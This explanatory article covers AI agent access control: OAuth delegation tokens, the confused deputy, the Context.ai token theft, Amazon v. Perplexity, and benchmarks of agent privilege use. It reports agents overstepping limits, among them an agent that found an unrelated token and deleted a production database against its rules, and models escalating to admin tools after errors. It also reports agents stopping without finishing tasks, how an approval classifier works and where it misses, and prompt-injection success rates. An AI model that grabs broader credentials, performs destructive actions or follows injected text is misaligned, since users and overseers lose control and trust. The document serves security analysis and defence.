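OAuth has an extension for carrying the user's identity across several legs. In token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2020, a program gives an authorisation server one token and receives another for a different system. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the new token makes the program indistinguishable from the user, from delegation, where the token names both. The contents of a delegation token for the invoice agent might look like this:

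```json
{"sub": "clerk@company.example",
 "aud": "https://ledger.company.example",
 "scope": "ledger.read ledger.amend",
 "exp": 1784541600,
 "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}}
```

The first line identifies the clerk as the subject, the person whose authority the token carries. The next three lines give the token's intended system, scopes, and expiry time in seconds since 1970. The last line identifies the agent as the actor. The ledger can now apply the clerk's permissions, add stricter limits for agents, and log both names.

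An agent may also give part of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts or calls for a smaller task. The invoice agent could have one sub-agent search the email and another amend the ledger. If it passes them its own token, the ledger's log will show the invoice agent as the actor even when a sub-agent made the request. The email sub-agent will also have permission to amend the ledger, which it doesn't need. If each sub-agent uses its own service account, the log will show the sub-agent but neither the clerk nor the invoice agent.

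Token exchange can preserve the chain. The invoice agent's software requests a new token for the ledger sub-agent, with fewer scopes if possible, and the authorisation server nests one actor inside another:

```json
"act": {"sub": "ledger-sub-agent",
        "act": {"sub": "invoice-agent"}}
```

Under the standard, the receiving system bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor. The record of earlier actors helps an auditor but doesn't restrict what the sub-agent can do. The method also depends on every agent in the chain using it, and on an authorisation server that all the systems trust. That is easier to arrange inside one company than between several.

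Even a complete chain of names doesn't show what instructions were passed along it. The clerk told the agent to "sort out the difference", and the agent might have told the sub-agent to "approve the invoice", but the token contains neither sentence. Investigators would have to look for them in the agents' own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these logs can be very large and repetitive, and that agents may start sub-agents in ways their operators can't see. Running the task again may not help, since an agent can act differently on the same prompt.

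The agencies give the example of several agents that together wrongly approve a payment. One plans, one retrieves records and one executes. Each has a limited role and its own log, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the error. Their recommendations include keeping a single audit log of all exchanges between agents, recording the chains of who granted what to whom, setting an expiry time on each delegation, and denying agents write access to the logs. Scott similarly advises giving each sub-agent only the access its part of the work requires and removing that access when the work ends.

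### The confused deputy

A program that acts for other people while holding authority of its own can cause a problem much older than AI agents. Norm Hardy described it in a 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He said the story was nearly true, with some details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler stored statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the file with the company's billing records. Customers couldn't write to that file, but they could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open it for writing because the compiler had permission, and the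 debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a password, and every permission check worked as designed. The compiler was the deputy. It had its own permission to write to the directory and the customer's permission to write to the customer's files, but when it tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which permission it was using. The customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler's own permission allowed the write to the directory.

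Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would not have had one for that file.

Ji and colleagues describe the same pattern on Android phones, where an app without permission to read the phone's location can get the location through the settings app, which has permission. They also apply the term to an agent that sends instructions to another agent with wider access. The clerk who gets a shared agent to change a supplier's bank details is in the position of Tymshare's customer. If the agent had to use the clerk's token for the clerk's tasks, the ledger would refuse the change, much as a capability would have protected the billing file. This doesn't help if the clerk is allowed to make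 the change and the instruction comes from someone else, such as the writer of an email the agent reads.

In the six agencies' main procurement scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.

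The agencies call this a confused deputy. They emphasise that the log entries look legitimate because the trusted agent did perform the actions, which delays detection. The scenario is invented and also includes several other faults, such as the over-broad access and the compromised tool, but it shows why an agent is a more exposed deputy than a compiler. Tymshare's compiler accepted a file name from the customer, and its developers could have added a check on that one input. The procurement agent accepts requests in ordinary language from tools, suppliers and other agents, any of which could influence how it uses its authority.

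### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

An attacker can also bypass the agent and steal the tokens that its provider stores. This happened in 2026 to users of Context.ai, a small company whose AI Office Suite offered agents that could build documents and act in the user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, had connected the suite to a Google work account.

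Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai Incident Means for You* why the connection was useful to an attacker. Once a user consents, Google issues access and refresh tokens, which the application stores on its own servers so it can call Google on the user's behalf. A provider with many users therefore holds many people's tokens in one place.

Context.ai reported in *Security Update* (2026) that it found and stopped an intruder in its Amazon-hosted systems in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it believed was affected, and shut down the suite. In April, it concluded from information Vercel provided that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's email and document system, Google Workspace. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled any tokens the intruder had already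 copied, because Google issues and checks them.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. These held environment variables, which are settings that customers' programs read when they run. The intruder listed and decrypted the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. Unmarked variables can still include database passwords and access keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any secrets stored in them.

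Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with Vercel's published software packages, and it closed the incident on 16 October. The compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations.

Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai says that the employee granted "Allow All" permissions and that Vercel's settings appear to have let an individual do so for a company account. Both accounts can be true, since the intruder needed the stolen token, and a token with narrower scopes would have given them less access.

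Neither company reports that an AI model made a bad decision. Any application that stores OAuth tokens carries the same risk, including a scripted one, so the case is evidence about delegated access in general. It applies to agents because a company that promises an agent will act across all of someone's applications has a reason to request broad access and keep it. Google could confirm that the token was valid, but a valid bearer token doesn't prove that the application presenting it is the one the user chose.

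### Permission from the user and permission from the service

The clerk can authorise an agent to use the clerk's account, but the company that runs the service may not want agents there. OAuth normally requires permission from both, because the user approves the access and the service decides which software it will issue tokens to. An agent that works through the user's browser doesn't need such a token, so it can use a service that has never agreed to give it access.

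Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been in a US court dispute over this since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to send a distinctive one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

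Amazon argued that it needed the identification for security. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity was evading its efforts to identify the agent, and cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product. Both explanations could be true, because a shop must be able to distinguish agents from customers to apply different limits to them, and that ability also lets it exclude a rival.

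Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent favorable to Amazon. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even when users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent on Amazon while the case continued. Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

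The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* summarises. The browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

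Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed them. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. The comparison seems weak technically, since a form-filler doesn't choose which pages to visit. But the court was interpreting a criminal statute as well as a civil one, and it was reluctant to adopt a new reading that could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. It also limited its decision to the evidence in this case.

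The ruling means that, on this evidence, Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon under the anti-hacking laws. It does not mean that a user's permission replaces the service's, and Amazon can still enforce its contract with customers or block agents by technical means. Amazon soon tried both. After the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider on 10 September, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use.

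Amazon said Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment details, because it uses them from secure storage. Even if Meta's description is right, Amazon receives requests that look like the customer's own.

On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity but let its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). The August decision relied on a particular account of which computers contacted Amazon's, so the law could treat another version of the same agent differently.

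### NIST's project on agent identity

The US standards institute NIST has begun to consider how organisations should identify agents and record whom they act for. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project to test existing identity standards on agents in a laboratory, using commercial products, and to publish a practical guide. They list six standards or pairs of standards as candidates:

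| Standard | What it does | How it could help with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data | Gives tool servers a common way to request authorisation |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens for delegated access | Limits what an agent may do for a user |
| OpenID Connect | Adds sign-in and identity information to OAuth | Identifies the user behind a request |
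| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running software | Let a system verify which agent is calling it |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes an agent's accounts when it goes out of use |
| Next Generation Access Control | Represents access policies as a graph of users, resources and attributes | Supports delegation and policies that change after an event |

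Most of these predate current agents, and organisations already use several of them for staff and ordinary software. They may still fall short for agents, judging by the paper's questions to the public, which cover how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf, how to tie its actions to a person's approval so that nobody can later deny them, and how an agent might convey the intent of an action. OAuth's basic scopes and expiry times don't convey that intent.

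The project would begin with agents inside organisations, such as assistants for office work, security analysis and software development. It would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't address a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity. Inside a company, one administrator can require every agent to register and every system to log both names, but a public website has to deal with agents whose developers may not want to identify them.

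NIST took comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, is the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November by one of the paper's authors. It still describes the laboratory project as a planned one.

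## How much access to grant

Once a system can tell which agent is calling and for whom, somebody has to decide what that agent may do. Security engineers usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the principle its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and applied it to people as well as programs. They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens later investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

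An administrator can follow the principle closely with the payment script, because its code shows exactly which permissions it needs.

The invoice agent needs different permissions for different invoices. In the notation of Ji and colleagues, T_q is the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request q. A fixed set of permissions P that never holds the agent up has to cover every request it might receive:

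P ⊇ T_q₁ ∪ T_q₂ ∪ … ∪ T_qₙ

While an agent works on one task, it also has access that the task doesn't require. This surplus grows with the variety of the agent's work. For example, an agent that occasionally corrects suppliers' bank details can also change them while it is checking a delivery charge.

If the administrator grants less access, the agent gets stuck more often. Suppose it starts with permission to read orders and delivery records. Before it could settle the £500 difference, the clerk would have to consider four separate requests: to read the email, to read the contracts, to write to the supplier, and finally to amend the ledger.

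### One GitHub token

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a real example of the same dilemma. Programmers use GitHub to store code in repositories and to discuss bugs in entries called issues. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub's MCP server and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The user authenticates with a classic personal access token (an older type of GitHub credential) that has the `repo` scope.

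| | What the task needs | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | About 40 |
| Tools that can write | None | 16 |
| Repositories | 1 | Every repository the user can access |

In the researchers' example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If each tool on each repository counts as a separate permission, the task needs 2 permissions but the token grants roughly 2,000, about 800 of which let the agent change something.

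GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that could only read that repository would be enough for the summary. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that might concern another repository. The user can create a new token for each job, but many people would understandably keep the classic one.

### When several tools would do the job

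Surplus access would matter less if agents reliably chose the least privileged tool that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, business and healthcare. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, such as an administrator's override. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a high-privilege tool. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

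In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The model called the adviser's enrolment tool and got an error message that the service was briefly unreachable. It then called an administrator's tool that forced the entry through without the usual checks, although it could have tried again or used the registrar's tool.

The researchers made the first call to every ordinary tool fail with a temporary error like this one, and let later calls succeed. The high-privilege tools always worked the first time. Each agent had five turns. The main measure, OPUR@5, is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a high-privilege tool within those turns while an ordinary tool was still untried. The general definition behind it counts the choice of a tool t_h at step i as over-privileged if

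∃ t_ℓ ∈ Uᵢ such that p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h)

Here p(t) is the privilege level of tool t, and Uᵢ is the set of adequate tools that the agent has not yet ruled out.

Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.2 at 9.7%. Temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios, but it did so as its first choice in only 5, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

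These test conditions are harsher than ordinary work because every ordinary tool fails once and no high-privilege tool ever does. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test with and without the failures on three small models. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 70.4% of scenarios with the failures and 8.1% without them. So the high rates mostly measure how a model reacts to tool failures. But real services also go down, and an agent with a broad token can then use the override.

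General safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate test of harmful tasks fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked much better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

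The follow-up tested a simpler remedy, telling the agent how much privilege each tool has. The researchers ran eight models on all 544 scenarios under five conditions. The first added nothing. Another ended each tool's description with a label giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Another added a written instruction to follow least privilege and retry at the same level, and another combined the labels with the instruction. The last, a control, added irrelevant labels giving a typical response time.

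The next table shows five of the models. "Early escalation" is the benchmark's own measure, OPUR@5.

| Model | Early escalation, nothing added | With labels | With instruction | With both | Finished with ordinary tools only, nothing added | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
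| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels reduced early escalation on every model with room to improve, but the response times did not. Much of the apparent gain from labels alone came from delayed escalation. OPUR@5 doesn't count a high-privilege call made after the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each of those would have worked on a second attempt. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B tended to try all three without success and then use the override. It still used a high-privilege tool in 73.0% of scenarios, down from 77.2%. With both labels and the instruction, that fell to 39.3%.

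Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks when the researchers added nothing. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. That is safe, but a user would have to step in to get the job done.

The exact rates are not very stable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original test and 12.9% in the follow-up, where, after its first error, it often called tools that did not exist. The researchers note that tool order, model settings and hosting differed between the two tests. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because each model received the same scenarios with the tools in the same order.

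*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, the written instructions that agents open for particular kinds of work. The researchers tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management, with skills and tools at five privilege levels hidden from the models. In 600 requests, the model had to choose the least powerful adequate skill from a set of 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and still failed 35.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4 failed 52.7% of the time. In another 1,543 requests, the researchers gave the model the right skill, with its limits stated plainly, and asked which tools it would use. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%.

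The wording of the request greatly affected how often models chose the wrong skill. They did so 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary authority fairly clear, and 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it hinted at a broader scope than the task required. For tool choice, every model failed at least 75% of the time when a broader tool needed fewer details filled in.

These figures probably overstate how often an agent would cause trouble. A broad reading of a broad request may be a fair guess at what the user wants. In the tool task, a selection counted as over-privileged if it included anything outside the reference set, so an unnecessary but harmless tool could count as a failure. The models also named tools without running them. Still, they often chose tools outside the limits they had been given. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model should enforce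 such limits.

### Asking a person each time

Another way to resolve the dilemma is to give the agent few permissions in advance and have a person approve anything beyond them. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file.

Critics of this arrangement often cite a 93% approval rate, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa do. The figure is the share of permission prompts that users accept, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It does not give the number of prompts, the period they cover or how risky the requests were.

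The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 7% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would someone who approved 93% at random. To tell them apart, you would need to know which requests were dangerous and how many of those each person refused.

Anthropic later published better evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some things. The comparison is only suggestive, since a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

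The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own data at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with its own product. But even if the true detection rate were much higher than 13.6%, human approval would still not look like a dependable safeguard.

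Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms that people could routinely apply correctly. When a prompt appears dozens of times a day, people tend to approve it out of habit, without checking the request.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's replacement, called auto mode, gives most approvals to a classifier. Here the classifier is itself a language model, but it only decides whether to allow or block an action. Harmless operations such as reading files go ahead without it, as do edits inside the project's own folder. For most other actions, including shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, the March version worked like this:

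1. A fast filter examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
3. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

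The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out hostile text the agent may have read in them.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic had tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

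In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier must infer T_q from a request that leaves much of it unspecified.

In one of Anthropic's internal examples, somebody asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records. Contrary to the principle of least privilege, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the attempt. A fixed rule could also have blocked that role, but it would have done so even when somebody needed to assign it.

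Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Developers chose the mode themselves and may have used auto mode for different work, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

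A sandbox avoids some of these judgements by running the agent in an isolated space where it can do little damage. According to Anthropic's March post, sandboxes are safe but need a lot of maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The invoice agent would be of little use in a sandbox without access to the ledger.

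### Access that outlasts the task

Many users who face frequent prompts grant permission once and leave it in place. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

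In addition, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These numbers come from the product's usage data, so they don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. But they cover only one coding agent, so they are weak evidence about companies that connect agents to payroll or accounts.

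Excess access is also common in systems that don't involve AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of several cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also cite academic research from 2022 that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically, for instance when someone changes the code. Microsoft has a commercial interest in reporting excess permissions because it sells software for managing them, but the academic research also found that they were common.

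Administrators were already granting unnecessary permissions before they used agents. An unused permission does less harm in a script, because it stays unused unless someone changes the code or steals the credential. An agent may use any permission it holds if the model decides it would help with the task. It may also use a credential that nobody meant to give it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching through settings and files for other tokens.

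### The PocketOS deletion

Something similar happened at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS's founder and Railway, which hosted the database, both gave accounts within days, and they agree on how the agent gained access.

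According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was using the model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor to do a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It then looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, which removed the production data in nine seconds.

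PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was account-scoped, Railway's broadest type, which gives access to everything in a customer's account. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that such a token could delete production data, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had it known. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

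Crane says Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, and lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which users can restrict further to one environment. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where they can be used, and Crane also wanted to limit which operations they allow.

A token restricted to staging could not have reached the production volume. But a token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have to work in production, and it could have deleted the volume there unless Railway also restricted what the token could do. PocketOS needed only permission to change domains. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

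A script for adding domains could have used the same token for years without deleting anything, since its code would contain no deletion command. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent's request exactly as it would one from a deployment script, because the token was valid.

Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation afterward is weak evidence of what caused its action, but Crane confirms that the rules it quoted were consistent with Cursor's instructions and the project's own. One of them prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule might not have applied if read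 literally, though its purpose was clear.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. The deletion had made the backups appear unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters.

Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. The delay protects customers even when an agent's token grants too much access, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will need.

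Crane also wanted a person to confirm destructive operations through a channel that the agent can't use. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended a similar check, which they called separation of privilege, because a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. The check would help only if the person looked at the request before confirming it, so the company would have to keep such requests rare.

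An undo period doesn't help once someone has copied private code, and a payment may be very hard to recover once it has left the bank. When misuse would be irreversible, Parkinson and colleagues recommend either never granting the agent the permission or requiring approval for each use.

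## When retrieved text changes what the agent does

The invoice agent searches the supplier's emails for news of a price rise. It may also find a message saying the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent has permission to correct suppliers' bank details and is about to approve a £4,300 payment. If the message is genuine, the agent needs the new number to pay the right account, but if a fraudster sent it, the agent will send them the money.

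This message could not affect the payment script, which doesn't read correspondence. Even if the same sentences appeared in a comments field on the invoice, the script would at most copy them into a record and continue to the same next step. The fraud classifier is easier to mislead, because a supplier who knows which figures it uses could arrange an invoice to get a low score, but hostile input can only make it output a wrong label.

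An agent's next action depends on everything it has read. In the notation π(· | q, hₜ), the user's request q and the history hₜ are separate symbols, but the model receives both as one sequence of text. The surrounding software marks which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but these marks are also part of the text, and only the model's training makes it give the user's part priority.

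Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases. A carelessly written program may paste a customer's name into a database command, so a specially written name can change the command. Programmers usually prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never executes the name. A language model has no such separate channel because it interprets everything in its context.

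Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or tool result, and NIST also uses the term "agent hijacking". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises them. Each of those agents would then be a confused deputy, meaning that it would use its user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the email.

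### Information the task needs, or an attempted fraud

The message about the new bank account may only state that the account has changed, without instructing the agent to do anything. The agent can't tell from the wording whether this is true, because a fraudster can copy a genuine notice and change only the account number. As with the duplicate invoice, even a better-trained agent would need more information to tell a genuine notice from a fraudulent one.

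That information has to come from somewhere the sender can't control, such as a phone call to the supplier on a number the company already had on file. Replying to the email or checking that it came from the supplier's mail system isn't enough, because the fraudster may have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

Clerks face this fraud too, and a person could easily make the same mistake as an agent that believes the message. If the email instead asked for copies of other suppliers' contracts and the agent sent them, it would be making a mistake few clerks would make. A filter that looks for commands might catch the second email but could easily miss the first.

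### When following new instructions is part of the job

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training agents to ignore all instructions in retrieved text, as a safety measure, would remove something users want. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The user never mentioned the second issue but gets a better answer. Tool descriptions and skills are also useful only if they change an agent's behaviour.

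The researchers say the difference between a useful adjustment and a harmful injection rests on the provenance of the text, meaning where it came from, and on how far it changes the task. Here is how those two tests might apply to the invoice agent:

| Text the agent finds | Where it came from | What it would change | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract clause on when new prices apply | The company's own contract store | The amount to approve | Apply it |
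| A note in the ledger tool's description on how to record a dispute | Software the company installed | The format of one entry | Follow it |
| A suggestion to consult the attached price list | The supplier's email | One more document to read | Read it, and check it against the contract |
| New bank details | An email that appears to be from the supplier | Where the money goes | Confirm by phone first |
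| A request for other suppliers' contracts | The same email | Who sees unrelated private records | Refuse |

The text in the last three rows comes from much the same source, and the rows differ only in how much the text changes what the agent does. The source matters more when the change is large. The agent could reasonably accept new bank details if the finance manager had entered them in the supplier database.

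Ordinary software does something very similar when it loads code dynamically, fetching and running additional code while it is working. Web pages do this constantly, for example to show a map or an advertisement from another company. Browsers make this reasonably safe by putting a boundary around the new code. They can restrict which outside scripts a page loads and which of the page's data those scripts can read, isolate outside content in its own frame, and check that a script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it.

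Christodorescu and colleagues find that the comparison between agents and the web fails at three points. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, but the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. Isolation in agents is either missing or dependent on the model's training, in which case it works only with some probability. And a website has an owner who decides what code to include, while an agent's user often gives a vague request and expects the agent to discover the rest.

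When an MCP server changes a tool description during a task, the host typically passes the new text to the model, whereas a browser blocks a changed script if the developer has set it to check for changes.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition organised by the AI security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model followed some of the injected instructions, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

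Gray Swan turns the attacks from such competitions into a benchmark to test many models on the same attacks. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which aim at irreversible harm such as leaked data or unintended payments. Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction in 0.1% of single attempts, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 1.0%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest chance over 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, but the other models may have had some.

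Most of the risk for Fable 5.1 was in operating a computer through its screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, which is the closest of the three to the invoice agent's work.

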